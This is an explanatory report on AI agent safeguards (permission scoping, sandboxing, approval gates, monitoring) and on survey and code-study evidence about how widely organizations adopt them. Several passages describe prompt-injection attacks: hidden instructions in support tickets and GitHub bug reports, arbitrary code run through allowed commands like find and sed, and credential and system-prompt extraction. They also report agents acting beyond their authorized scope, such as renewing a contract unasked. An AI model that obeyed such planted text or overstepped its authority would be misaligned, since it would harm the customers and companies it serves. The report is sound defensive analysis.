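# Why organizations adopt some AI agent safeguards readily and neglect others

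## What agent safeguards are and what each one asks of an organization

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model works through a task by calling tools, running code or using other software. The model picks an action, ordinary software called the harness executes it and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the task ends. Companies use agents to process invoices, answer customers and write code. They also put safeguards around them, which are technical or procedural measures that limit, record or interrupt what an agent does. Companies adopt some safeguards far more often than others. In a 2026 survey by the technology news outlet VentureBeat, 65% of companies enforced permissions on their agents and 18% isolated their high-risk agents, according to its article *Four of five enterprises that secured AI agent identities still can't contain*.

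Organizations have plenty of advice on agent safeguards, so a shortage of it does not explain why they adopt some and neglect others. In May 2026 the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, and five partner agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance on agents (CISA, 2026). According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the agencies called for isolation, identity management, strict privilege limits, continuous monitoring and human approval of high-impact actions. Companies and research groups gave much the same advice when the US standards body NIST asked for comments on agent security. The most common recommendation in those comments combined minimal permissions, isolation and controls that operate while the agent runs, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*.

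### Four safeguards on one support agent

A retailer might use an agent to answer support tickets. The agent reads each ticket, looks up the customer's record and issues refunds through the payment system. It sometimes also runs a small script, for instance to add up the lines of an order file a customer attached.

This ordinary job combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a channel to the outside. Some practitioners call this combination the "lethal trifecta", a term repeated in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. It makes the agent vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. A ticket might contain a line telling the agent to look up other customers' addresses and paste them into its reply. One proposed remedy is to deny every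 agent at least one of the three capabilities, but a support agent cannot do its job without reading tickets, seeing records and writing to customers, so the retailer has to limit the damage some other way.

Permission scoping limits which data, tools and actions the agent's credentials allow. Its strict form, least privilege, gives the agent only the access its task needs. The retailer might give the support agent its own account, a role that can read customer records but not export or delete them, and a refund permission capped at $200. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of security, describes a more fine-grained version. Each task gets a token, which the company's systems exchange for short-lived credentials, each valid for one resource and one kind of action. The agent could then access the record of the customer whose ticket is open, but no other customer's.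 If it followed an injected instruction to look up another customer's address, the database would deny the request. None of the other safeguards would reliably prevent that disclosure. An isolated agent still has a connection to the database because its job requires one. Hardly any company would make staff approve every record lookup, and a log shows the disclosure only after it has happened.

Isolation, also called sandboxing, means running the agent in a bounded environment that limits what it can reach, regardless of what its credentials allow. The environment may be a container, which restricts a program's view of files and processes but shares the core of the operating system with other programs on the machine, or a virtual machine, which has its own operating system. Suppose the attached order file contains planted code, and the agent's script executes it on a server where an engineer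 once saved a database password. The agent's role never included that password, but the planted code can read it from the disk. In a properly isolated environment, the code would find no password on the disk and could not connect to an outside address.

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, attempted a similar theft against four open-source agents. They messaged each agent over its chat channel to try to make it hand over credentials stored on the machine. The attack worked against OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, and failed against the other three agents, which ran with one.

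An approval gate is a point at which the agent must wait for a person or a rule to allow an action. For example, a customer might use a plausible story and a doctored photograph of a broken television to request a $180 refund. The agent's role covers refunds and its environment connects to the payment system, so neither scoping nor isolation would stop the refund. A gate on refunds above $100 would hold the payment until someone had looked at the photograph. OpenAI describes a subtler case, in which an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and the amount may fall within the agent's limits, but nobody authorized it to commit the company to a contract. A gate controls only the action it guards, so requiring staff to approve each outgoing message does not stop the agent from reading a sensitive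 record to draft it.

Monitoring means recording and reviewing an agent's actions, during the run or afterwards. It can reveal harm that no single action shows. For example, if word spreads that the agent pays any claim under $100, it may issue four hundred $60 refunds in a week, costing the retailer $24,000. Each refund is within the agent's role, too small to need approval and made over a permitted connection, so someone has to compare the totals to notice the problem. The log must also distinguish the agent's actions from those of staff who use the same systems. Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer of the security company CrowdStrike, told VentureBeat that most default logging configurations cannot do this.

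An agent with correctly scoped permissions can still misuse them. Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security and trust officer, described customer incidents to VentureBeat in which the agent passed every identity check and then took a specific action that nobody had authorized. Similarly, an agent isolated in a virtual machine can still pay the wrong person through the payment connection it was given. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes government tests in which agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet while the isolated environment worked as its builders intended. A company that already has scoped permissions can therefore still benefit from isolation, and vice versa.

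### What must exist before each safeguard works

Scoping has an advantage because nearly every company of any size already has an identity system, software that issues accounts and controls what each can access. The system holds roles for employees and service accounts for programs, and it issues tokens, strings of characters that programs use to prove what they may do. A company can add an agent as another account in this system. Microsoft, which sells such a system, presents agents this way, under the same access controls as human users and applications.

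The advantage is greatest for loose scoping. Strict scoping requires much more. Microsoft lists a dedicated identity with a named owner, roles built around small units of work, a list of approved tools, and extra privileges that expire. Every service the agent calls should also recheck the agent's authority instead of trusting the software that forwarded the request. Someone at the retailer therefore has to write down which fields of a customer record a refund decision requires, and the payment system has to enforce the $200 limit itself. Teams under pressure skip this work. Microsoft describes a common sequence in which a team gives an agent a broad read-only role because that is quick, the job grows to include fixing what the agent finds, and the team grants wide write access without redesigning the role.

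Existing identity standards also fit agents imperfectly. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the standards' designers assumed predictable software and a single authenticated party behind each request. The support agent has its own account, works for the retailer and responds to a customer, so it is not obvious whose rights should govern a given lookup. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among those who wrote to NIST that established security practice remains relevant to agents but needs adapting.

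Isolation starts with much less in place. The retailer needs somewhere to run the agent, ideally an environment that it can create for one ticket and destroy afterwards. The harness does not supply this, and OpenAI warns that a harness alone does not guarantee isolation. The retailer also needs network rules that let the agent reach the model provider, the customer database and the payment system but block everything else, and a way to move the order file into the environment and the total out of it. The agent needs a credential to call the payment system, and planted code would look for any credential left in the environment. OpenAI's answer is a separate credential manager that issues short-lived access and keeps the stored secret out of the model's working text.

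A sandbox also needs upkeep. When the payment provider changes an address, a script requires a new library, or the operating system inside the container needs a patch, the agent stops working or becomes less safe until someone updates the sandbox. The boundary must also be complete. Pirch and colleagues note that a sandbox no longer gives full protection once a tool can reach an unrestricted command line or use an unfiltered channel. Specialists disagree about how strong the isolation should be, and Cognition, which makes coding agents, urged NIST to favour virtual machines over containers.

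An approval gate requires little new infrastructure, but somebody must list the actions that count as consequential and set the thresholds. The agent must be able to pause and resume, and a person with the authority to refuse must be available. OpenAI advises showing that person the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, since a reviewer can learn almost nothing from the name of a familiar service.

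Monitoring requires records that connect the person or system that started the task to the agent, its action and the result. Microsoft warns against logging only the model's written responses, because the resulting trail looks complete but is useless to an investigator. The records also need protection from the agent. Pirch and colleagues found that most agents write to a simple log file that a malicious add-on can overwrite. A reviewer who spots a problem needs one control to stop the agent and another to revoke its credentials, because a token already issued may keep working after the agent has stopped.

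| Safeguard | What must exist first | Who usually owns it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission scoping | An account, roles and tokens; checks at each service | Identity team, with the product team defining the task |
| Isolation | A container or virtual machine; network rules; a route for data and secrets; maintenance | Platform engineers, with the network, security and product teams |
| Approval gate | A list of consequential actions; a way to pause; reviewers with authority | Product team and the department whose money or data is at stake |
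| Monitoring | A distinct agent identity; protected logs; reviewers; a way to stop the agent | Security operations, with records from the product and platform teams |

Who owns the work of a safeguard matters as much as how much work it takes. When the product team wants a role for its agent, it files a request with the identity team, which handles such requests every day. Isolation seldom has a single team that can handle the whole request. The platform engineers who run the containers do not know which libraries the refund scripts use, and the product team, which does know, cannot change the network rules.

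What a safeguard requires of an organization also depends on who operates the agent. If the retailer rents its support agent from a provider that runs the whole platform, the provider takes on much of the responsibility for infrastructure and for separating its own customers from one another, according to OpenAI. The retailer still decides which data the agent may see and which actions need approval. It could truthfully report that it scopes permissions but has built no isolation, even though its agent runs inside the provider's isolation. That isolation may protect the retailer from the provider's other customers, but it does not stop the agent from misusing the retailer's own payment connection.

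### Costs, defaults and nominal adoption

Each safeguard requires one-time work to fit it to existing systems, and then places an ongoing burden on every task through delay, computing, failed tasks and staff time. For the support agent, a basic role requires little integration work and adds little ongoing burden. Isolation takes a lot of integration work unless a suitable platform already exists, and its ongoing burden depends on how often it blocks legitimate work. With an approval gate, nearly all the burden is ongoing. If the agent proposes 2,000 refunds a day, a tenth of them exceed the threshold and each of those takes two minutes to check, the retailer pays for 400 minutes of staff time daily, most of a working day for one person.

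The daily burden of a safeguard can also make it less effective. A reviewer facing 200 requests a day starts to click through them, and the Frontier Model Forum worries that such approval gates create an "illusion of oversight". OpenAI says that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push employees towards tools the company governs less.

Default settings determine who has to do the integration work. If the supplier ships the agent with a working sandbox switched on, the customer gets isolation without having to set it up. Compatibility is one reason suppliers hesitate to do this. Nanobot, one of the agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, has a sandbox that works only on Linux, so its developers leave it off by default to keep the program compatible with Windows and macOS. Linux users can switch it on if they know it exists.

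Nominal adoption means that an organization reports having a safeguard, whether or not it enforces it tightly enough to matter. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* describes a survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates and the security vendor Cequence, in which 54.5% of organizations required a unique identity for each agent and enforced the rule, while another 32.2% had the rule on paper but did not enforce it consistently. Counting every organization with the rule would put adoption at almost 87%. TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds* reports a wider gap among the same 202 respondents, between the 94% who were confident that their agents did not have excessive access and the 33% who granted access on the principle of least privilege. Cequence has a commercial interest in finding such gaps,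 though both figures come from the respondents' own answers.

Isolation can also exist in name only. A container that can read the server's whole disk and contact any address provides little isolation, and small mistakes in otherwise serious sandboxes let Pirch and colleagues alter one agent's configuration and extract another's hidden instructions. But a company has to build or buy something before it can claim isolation, whereas every account in an identity system already comes with some limit on its access. A retailer whose support agent can open every customer's record can therefore still truthfully say that it restricts what its agents can do.

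## What companies say they have adopted: the surveys

VentureBeat surveyed companies about agent security several times in 2026. In one survey, 65% of companies reported enforcing permissions and 18% reported isolating their high-risk agents, but the two figures were much closer in an earlier survey. Surveys by other organizations raise a further doubt, because many companies that are confident about their agents' access also report granting those agents extensive access.

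### The VentureBeat waves

The series began with small samples. VentureBeat reports that 108 companies answered from January to March, including 50 in February and 20 in March. With 20 answers, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. VentureBeat used these responses to describe three stages of agent security, in which a company observes its agents, then enforces limits on them, then isolates them. It concluded that most companies had stopped at observation.

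Another 110 companies answered in April and May, and 107 in June. According to VentureBeat's *The agent security gap*, the June respondents all worked at companies with more than 100 employees, and two thirds of those companies had 1,000 or fewer. Almost half of the respondents made the final decision on AI purchases. They had chosen to take part, and VentureBeat warns readers to treat the results as a rough indication.

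The June respondents described what agent security looked like at their company in practice, and could report more than one measure. Of these respondents, 47% said their company observed agent activity, 49% said it enforced scoped permissions at runtime (while the agent works), and 30% said it isolated its highest-risk agents in sandboxes.

By August VentureBeat had reported the later survey wave, which produced the 65% and 18% figures. It reported that only 8% of companies did both. The sample was probably about as large as June's. Eleven companies gave every agent its own identity and also isolated their riskiest agents. VentureBeat's headline implies that these were about one in five of the companies with separate identities, which would be roughly 55 companies. Those companies were 49% of the sample, so about 110 companies answered.

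| | June wave | Later wave | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce scoped permissions at runtime | 49% | 65% | +16 (±13) |
| Isolate highest-risk agents | 30% | 18% | −12 (±11) |
| Give every agent its own identity | 32% | 49% | +17 (±13) |
| Had an agent security incident or near-miss | 54% | 53% | −1 (±13) |

The margins in brackets are 95% margins of error. They assume that both samples were random and that the later one had 110 companies.

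VentureBeat's question allowed several answers, so companies that both enforce permissions and isolate agents did not have to leave one out, which would have created part of the gap. The June shares for observing, enforcing and isolating add up to 126%, and 8% of respondents in the later wave reported doing both. But the average company in June chose only 1.3 of the three options, which seems low. A company that enforces permissions while its agents run will nearly always have some record of what they did, yet more than half of the respondents did not report observing their agents. Some of them probably read the options as stages and ticked only the one they had reached. Since isolation is the last stage, companies that isolate would then have left out enforcement. The survey would undercount enforcement but not isolation, and the true gap would be wider than the reported one.

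The 8% of companies that do both is also lower than one would expect. If enforcement and isolation were independent, about 12% of companies (0.65 × 0.18) would do both, which is 13 companies in a sample of 110 rather than about 9. Only 44% of the companies that isolated also enforced permissions, against 70% of those that did not isolate. This is odd, because a security team that builds sandboxes would usually limit permissions too. Chance would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty. The gap would also appear if respondents ticked only their final stage, or if companies treated a sandbox as a replacement for tight permissions. If every company that isolated also enforced permissions, the enforcement share would be 75% instead of 65%.

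Sampling error alone cannot explain the gap. With about 110 respondents, the 18% has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 25%. The 65% has a margin of about 9 points, and the difference between the two is 47 points, plus or minus 13. In June the difference was only 19 points with a similar margin, so the June wave alone is consistent with either a modest gap or a large one.

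Isolation fell from 30% to 18%, a difference that two random samples of this size would show about one time in twenty-five if nothing had changed. But these samples were not random, and it is more likely that different kinds of companies answered than that many companies dismantled working sandboxes over a single summer. The other answers also moved abruptly, and *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the figure for VentureBeat's separate question about letting agents change live systems without human review fell from 75% to 56% in a month. Pooling the two security waves gives 57% enforcing and 24% isolating, which is probably a better guide than either wave alone.

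Company size may explain some of the fall. In June, 35% of companies with up to 1,000 employees isolated their riskiest agents, compared with 20% of larger ones. A later sample with more large companies would therefore show less isolation, but even one made up entirely of large companies would have shown about 20%. The size difference is uncertain, since the 20% represents about seven companies. If it is real, it is some evidence against the idea that companies neglect isolation because they lack engineers, since large companies have more of them.

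### Loose and strict permissions

The permission figures from the VentureBeat waves call for caution because some companies apparently gave contradictory answers. In June, 32% of respondents, or 34 companies, reported that every agent had its own managed identity. But when VentureBeat compared incident rates, it counted only 22 companies as having separate identities throughout. The other 12 had apparently also ticked an answer saying that some of their agents shared credentials. In total, 69% of companies reported that at least some agents shared credentials.

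The later wave has the same problem. The share of companies reporting separate identities rose to 49%, but VentureBeat's *Agentic security* still puts credential sharing at nearly two thirds of companies. The two shares total well over 100%, so at least one company in ten must have given both answers. Some respondents may have been thinking of different groups of agents, or of a policy their company had not finished applying.

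Sharing matters because a shared credential needs enough access for every agent that uses it. If the retailer's support agent used the same key as an agent that pays suppliers, the key would have to give access to both the customer records and the supplier accounts. Even if the company enforced the key's limits perfectly, the support agent could still pay a supplier.

VentureBeat found that 63.5% (47 of 74) of the companies with shared credentials had suffered an incident or near-miss, against 40.9% (9 of 22) of those that gave every agent its own identity. It argued that a difference this large suggests significance, but the difference falls just short of the usual statistical threshold because the second group is so small. Companies that give every agent its own identity may also be more careful in other ways, or run fewer agents.

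Respondents to the survey by Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) and Cequence worked at organizations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents, according to TechInformed, so some may have been describing plans rather than current practices. Of the 94% who were confident that their agents had no excess access, about half were very confident (48.5% of all respondents) and the rest were somewhat confident (45.5%). While 33% of the organizations practised least privilege, 38.1% granted broad standing access and reviewed it from time to time.

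At least 61% of the respondents were confident without practising least privilege, even if everyone who practised it was also confident. The very confident alone outnumbered those who practised least privilege by 16 points. Some of these people may have meant that their agents needed broad access, in which case it was not excessive. But *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 65% of the organizations had seen agents act beyond their intended scope. That makes this reading harder to sustain, because an agent can only do so if its access allows it. At least 59% of respondents must therefore have been confident despite having seen such a case, although some of them may have tightened the agent's access afterwards.

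A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and Aembit, which sells identity management for software, found similar habits. More than half of the organizations used identities designed for software, but 43% still relied on shared or generic service accounts, and 31% sometimes ran agents under a human user's identity, according to Security Point Break (2026). Nearly three quarters of respondents said agents often received more access than they needed. This result differs greatly from the 94% in the EMA survey, probably in large part because of the wording. It is easier to admit that agents in general often have too much access than to admit that one's own controls have failed.

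In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, 53% of organizations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions (*More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations*, 2026). EMA's figure was somewhat higher, at 65%.

The EMA survey also provides a direct check on VentureBeat's 65%. Enforcing permissions at runtime means deciding whether to allow an action when the agent attempts it. SecureWorld reports that only 34.2% of organizations in the EMA survey did this. Another 38% relied on periodic policy reviews, and 21% on standing permissions that stayed in place once set. The populations differ, since most of VentureBeat's respondents worked at smaller companies, but a gap of about 30 points on nearly the same practice suggests that many of VentureBeat's respondents counted any working access rule as enforcement.

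This narrows the gap considerably. EMA's figure for least privilege, 33%, is only about 15 points higher than VentureBeat's latest figure for isolation, 18%. The comparison understates scoping's lead a little, because it counts only a strict form of scoping but includes any sandbox a respondent chose to report, and some of those sandboxes are surely weak. Still, it is reasonable to conclude that the rate of strict scoping is well below 65%, and that most of the gap is between isolation and a loose form of scoping that companies can achieve with ordinary accounts and roles.

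### Monitoring an agent and stopping it

Figures on monitoring vary even more with the wording. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey on how far organizations can audit their agents. OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can't stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds* gives results from the software company Gravitee, which surveyed 919 executives and practitioners. Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* covers a survey by the security vendor Salt Security. AsiaAI.FYI's *AI Agent Risks* (2026) also gives EMA figures on the ability to stop an agent, and *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports a VentureBeat result on stopping agents with runaway costs.

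| What respondents reported | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Can audit every agent action | 49% | Zorz |
| Observe agent activity | 47% | VentureBeat, June wave |
| Can see what agents are doing at runtime | 21% | Gravitee, in OODA Loop |
| Fully track agents' actions | 12.5% | Salt Security, in Radar Digital |
| Detect and stop an agent automatically, within minutes | 32.2% | EMA, in AsiaAI.FYI |
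| Can interrupt an agent automatically | 17.5% | Salt Security, in Radar Digital |
| Cannot stop runaway agent spending in real time | 21% | VentureBeat, in Plumb |

In one survey, 49% of respondents said they audit every agent action, and in another, 12.5% said they fully track actions, which is almost the same thing. Sampling error could not explain a fourfold difference. Respondents can say they audit every action if the logs exist somewhere, but the word "fully" may remind them of systems whose logs nobody has connected. In the EMA survey, 46% could not completely trace what their agents had done over the past 30 days, so at most 54% could, which is closer to the higher figure.

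The Gravitee survey also found optimism about policy alongside poor visibility. Of the executives surveyed, 82% believed that their policies protected them against unauthorized agent actions, while 21% of organizations could see what their agents were doing at runtime. An executive without that visibility has little basis for knowing whether a policy works, even if it does.

The ability to stop an agent also depends on how quickly the company has to act. AsiaAI.FYI reports that, in addition to the 32.2% who could detect and stop an agent automatically, 54.5% would do so by hand, within hours. (SecureWorld gives the same two percentages for a different EMA question, on enforcing agent identities. This may be a coincidence, or somebody may have mixed up two results.) Hours are a long time for an agent that can make hundreds of calls a minute. *The AI agent kill switch problem* (Livingston,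 2026) argues that identity systems in particular cannot keep up with agents that work at machine speed. A company that relies on permissions alone may be unable to halt an action already under way, even if it can limit what the agent does later.

The share of companies that could interrupt an agent automatically (17.5%) is close to the share that isolated high-risk agents (18%). The match is accidental, since the questions and samples differ, but both safeguards require infrastructure around the running agent. Observing activity and setting permissions, which about half or more of VentureBeat's respondents reported, can begin with the logs and accounts a company already has.

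Approval gates are harder to place in this ranking because the surveys rarely specify which actions need approval. Zorz reports that 70% of organizations let agents act without human sign-off, but those actions could be anything from looking up an order to moving money. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 3,600 decision-makers in which more than half said their AI could act on its own and 87% saw a gap in approval and control. So even managers who allow autonomous action seem to consider their approval arrangements incomplete.

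### Existing tools and unclear owners

*My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a survey in which Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu, two security specialists, asked over 300 security professionals how their organizations protected AI systems in general. The most common answer was the general-purpose security tools and processes they already had, followed by features built in by AI and cloud providers, controls they had built themselves, and, last, products made specifically for AI security. Zeltser had expected the specialist products to rank higher, given how many are on the market.

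VentureBeat's question was about security tools for agents, but its respondents also made little use of specialist products. In June, 82% named a provider's built-in feature as their main layer of protection, while each specialist vendor had a share in the low single digits. In the later wave, 92% relied mainly on providers. The individual shares are unreliable, since OpenAI's controls went from 26% in April and May to 51% in June after VentureBeat changed the wording of the question. But the finding that specialists came last looks solid, because it held in both waves and in Zeltser and Yu's survey.

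These findings fit with how readily companies scope permissions, since an identity system is a typical general-purpose tool. They fit less well with how companies neglect isolation, because containers and virtual machines are general-purpose tools too, and most companies of this size already use them somewhere. Evidently, having the tool is not enough, and part of the difference must be the work of adapting it to an agent.

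Somebody also has to be responsible for that work, and Zeltser and Yu found that accountability for AI security is often unsettled. Most of the available figures measure whether a company could establish afterwards what an agent had done, which is a slightly different matter. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) reports a February survey of 300 enterprise leaders by Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud. Only 26% were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident. In the survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Aembit, 68% could not very clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. A company that cannot tell which agent acted will struggle to hold that agent's owner to account, even if it has formally assigned responsibility.

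Unused agents show the problem most plainly. *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* (Simmons) reports that the EMA respondents had paused or abandoned 30% of their agent pilots, and that many of these still had live credentials and access to production systems. A survey that the Cloud Security Alliance ran for the vendor Token Security also found weak practices for retiring agents. Presumably the team that started the pilot had moved on, and no other team knew there was an account to close. In the EMA survey, 47% of organizations had no automated central list of their agents. *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI agents* (Riley, 2026) describes the same difficulty in cloud systems.

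Companies also spend little on the risk from agents. Arkose's respondents spent an average of 6% of their security budgets on it, although 97% expected a serious incident within a year. Most of VentureBeat's June respondents spent a tenth or less.

### Biases in the surveys

People who answer a survey about agent security are probably more interested in it than their peers. VentureBeat acknowledges this when it describes its sample as companies "actively standing up agent security". This probably inflates the reported adoption of every safeguard, and nobody knows whether it inflates scoping more than isolation. Some surveys are open to anyone with the link. *AI Agent Security & Identity*, a questionnaire on SurveyMonkey, includes a question on whether agents have "defined permission scopes", with "all agents have defined, enforced scopes" as the most favourable answer. A company that has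 adopted scoping only nominally could choose that answer in good faith.

Most of the sponsors sell something that would help with the problems they report. Cequence, Aembit, Token Security and Zenity, which paid for the Alliance's survey on agents exceeding their permissions, all have products for controlling what software can access. Okta's *Survey* of 150 decision-makers is an especially clear example, because Okta sells identity systems and the survey concludes that software makers should adopt XAA, an access protocol Okta promotes. These sponsors have a reason to show that companies manage permissions badly, which calls for caution in using their figures to adjust VentureBeat's 65% downward. But VentureBeat does not sell identity products, and it found even more credential sharing than the Alliance and Aembit did. It does have an interest in striking results, since it presents them at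 a conference it runs.

The surveys also cover isolation poorly because of what their sponsors focus on. All of the isolation figures above come from VentureBeat, so they can't be checked against a second survey the way the permissions figures can be checked against EMA's.

A question's wording can change a result more than either kind of bias. In VentureBeat's June wave, 18% of companies reported a confirmed agent security incident, and 54% reported either an incident or a near-miss. The share with an incident is 41% according to Livingston, 47% in the Alliance's survey for Zenity and 88% in Gravitee's. Some of these figures cover the past year and others have no time limit, and respondents may have counted anything from a blocked request to a breach. The adoption figures deserve the same caution because they come from similar questions put to similar people.

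Some companies may also have no agents that need isolating. In another of VentureBeat's June surveys, reported in *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up*, 71% of companies said that a quarter or fewer of their "agents" could complete multi-step work on their own. The other agents were closer to chatbots. A chatbot that drafts text for a person to read needs an account, so its owner can report enforcing permissions, but it runs no code, so there is little reason to sandbox it. Companies that have only chatbots like this can sensibly leave out isolation, and the 18% figure makes them look more careless than they are.

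Other companies, like the retailer that rents its support agent, may have isolation that their provider runs. Nearly all of VentureBeat's respondents relied on security tools from their providers, and most were buyers and managers, who might not know what those tools isolate. For this to close the gap completely, 57% of the companies that reported no isolation would have to be isolating their riskiest agents without knowing it, which seems too many. But if only 34% of companies really check permissions when an agent acts, as in the EMA survey, the share needed falls to about 20%, which is quite possible.

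## What agent software ships with: studies of code and products

Companies told VentureBeat that they isolate agents far less often than they enforce permissions. One possible reason is that agent software offers little built-in isolation. Several research groups have read agents' code or attacked finished products, so this explanation can be checked.

### Isolation in the source code

*Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Wei, 2026) examines 70 publicly available agent projects, from small teaching programs to products of large AI companies. Wei fixed the list on 23 March 2026. Source code was open for 67 projects, and Wei classified the other three from other public evidence, including a leaked copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. AI agents followed a fixed procedure to search each project and flag relevant files, and human researchers made the classifications.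 When researchers rechecked 15 of the projects, 94% of the entries matched.

| What the project has | Share of 70 projects |
|---|---|
| No isolation | 17% |
| Separate process for tools | 45% |
| Container | 31% |
| WebAssembly sandbox | 7% |
| No audit trail | 40% |
| Plain-text logs | 35% |
| Structured records of who did what and when | 20% |
| Records that reveal tampering | 5% |

The largest group starts each tool as a separate process with basic resource limits. The agent keeps running if the tool crashes, but the tool can usually read whatever the user's account can read. If the retailer's support agent worked this way, planted code in an order file could still find the database password on the disk. This can be prevented with a container or with WebAssembly, a format for code that can access only what the host program gives it. So 38% of the projects had the kind of isolation that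 matters for agents, which limits what a tool can access, or 83% if separate processes count.

Some of Wei's figures are inconsistent. Wei reports that every project with containers also had a policy engine (software that checks actions against rules), compared with 23% of the other projects. But Wei also reports that 89% of projects had both, which is impossible if only 31% use containers. If the direction of the relationship is right, builders who isolate agents also tend to restrict their permissions. VentureBeat found the reverse among companies, and Wei's result makes it slightly more likely that VentureBeat's finding was an artefact of how respondents read the question.

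A larger study found sandboxes in more projects. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 open-source agents that each had at least 100 stars on GitHub in May 2026. Reviewers read code, settings, tests and documentation, and had to link every safeguard they recorded to evidence in the repository. The study did not measure how often two reviewers agreed.

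Of the 157 agents, 148 could run commands on their host machine, and isolation matters most for these. Among them, 137 (93%) had approval or authorization controls, 103 (70%) had sandboxing and 98 (66%) had permission policies. Sandboxes were thus slightly more common than permission policies in the code, whereas the company surveys showed a large gap between scoping and isolation.

The categories are broad, however. Approval controls include login checks on a programming interface, even though no person approves anything there. Sandboxing includes bounded workspaces and restricted modes as well as containers, which probably explains why 70% lies between Wei's 38% and 83%. More importantly, Dai and colleagues recorded what each repository contained, which does not show whether a safeguard is switched on or works.

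A control may also cover only part of the agent. In 152 of the 157 projects, the agent had several ways to exercise the same kind of power. Google's Gemini CLI, for example, has separate paths for shell commands, files, the browser and add-on servers, and a control on one path may not cover the others. Tests that could expose these gaps are uncommon. Although 95 projects had some security or safety tests, only 8 tested with prompt injections or similar hostile input.

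### Isolation under attack

Pirch and colleagues tested whether the safeguards stop attacks. They chose the most popular agent of each of four types: the full-featured OpenClaw, the security-focused IronClaw, the minimal Nanobot, and NemoClaw, which wraps OpenClaw in a container. They designed 16 attacks and reset the machine to the same state before each run. They judged the outcome by monitoring the operating system, for instance to see whether a protected file had changed. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three tries.

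Five of the attacks targeted things a sandbox should protect, such as the agent's own code, its configuration and stored credentials. All five worked against OpenClaw, one worked against IronClaw, one against NemoClaw, and none against Nanobot. But Nanobot's sandbox is off by default, and the researchers switched it on before the test, as its documentation recommends.

OpenClaw shows how far an agent's code and its default installation can differ. Its developers have written a container sandbox, and Wei labelled its safety mechanisms "enterprise", a term the same study elsewhere associates with containers, policy engines and audit trails. Yet all 16 attacks worked against OpenClaw with its recommended default settings.

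A working sandbox also fails to stop many attacks. Seven of the 16 attacks still worked against Nanobot with its sandbox on. None of the four agents could stop one user from reading another user's data or making the agent send messages to outsiders.

Most of this evidence comes from open-source projects, and companies with formal security reviews might do better. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that an IBM Research team carried out in 2025 on two proprietary products.

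One product was an assistant that proposed fixes for bugs reported on GitHub. The testers used a formatting trick to hide instructions in a bug report, so a person reading the page saw nothing unusual but the assistant read the full text. The assistant could run only commands from an approved list, but two of these, `find` and `sed`, can start other programs, so the testers could run any code they liked. This code ran in a container, but the container could connect to an outside server and reach cloud storage that held copies of customers' repositories.

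The other product was a platform on which customers built their own agents. It ran their code in a container with no limit on outgoing connections, and data from one session could remain accessible to later users. Both products would fall into Wei's container category, and a manager at either company could have reported in a survey that its agents were isolated. These cases show that a formal review process does not rule out such weak containers, though two products are too few to show how common they are.

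The team behind the GitHub assistant said it had assumed its cloud infrastructure was secure enough because it already hosted ordinary applications. The monitoring on that infrastructure raised no alarm during the attack because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service. The platform's builders said they had imposed few restrictions because they expected customers to add safeguards before using their agents in production.

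### How a builder's choice becomes an organization's choice

That last expectation leaves a lot to the customer. A safeguard that is on by default comes with the software, but if it is off, somebody at the company has to learn that it exists, get permission to change the setting, and check that the agent can still do its job. Until someone does, the company has no isolation, even though no one there decided against it. Customers may also assume that the builder has already handled isolation, and so not check.

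Current defaults vary, even within one product:

| Product | Isolation if the user changes nothing | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on a developer's computer | None; optional sandbox for shell commands | Anthropic |
| Claude Code in Anthropic's cloud | Virtual machine with restricted network access | Anthropic |
| OpenClaw | None for the main session | Eykholt and colleagues |
| IronClaw | WebAssembly sandbox for tools that it calls directly | Pirch and colleagues |
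| Nanobot | None; optional sandbox on Linux | Pirch and colleagues |
| NemoClaw | Container around the whole agent | Pirch and colleagues |

OpenAI's coding agent Codex is harder to classify. Dai and colleagues found that it applies a sandbox policy to shell commands, but the user's chosen mode determines how much a command may do.

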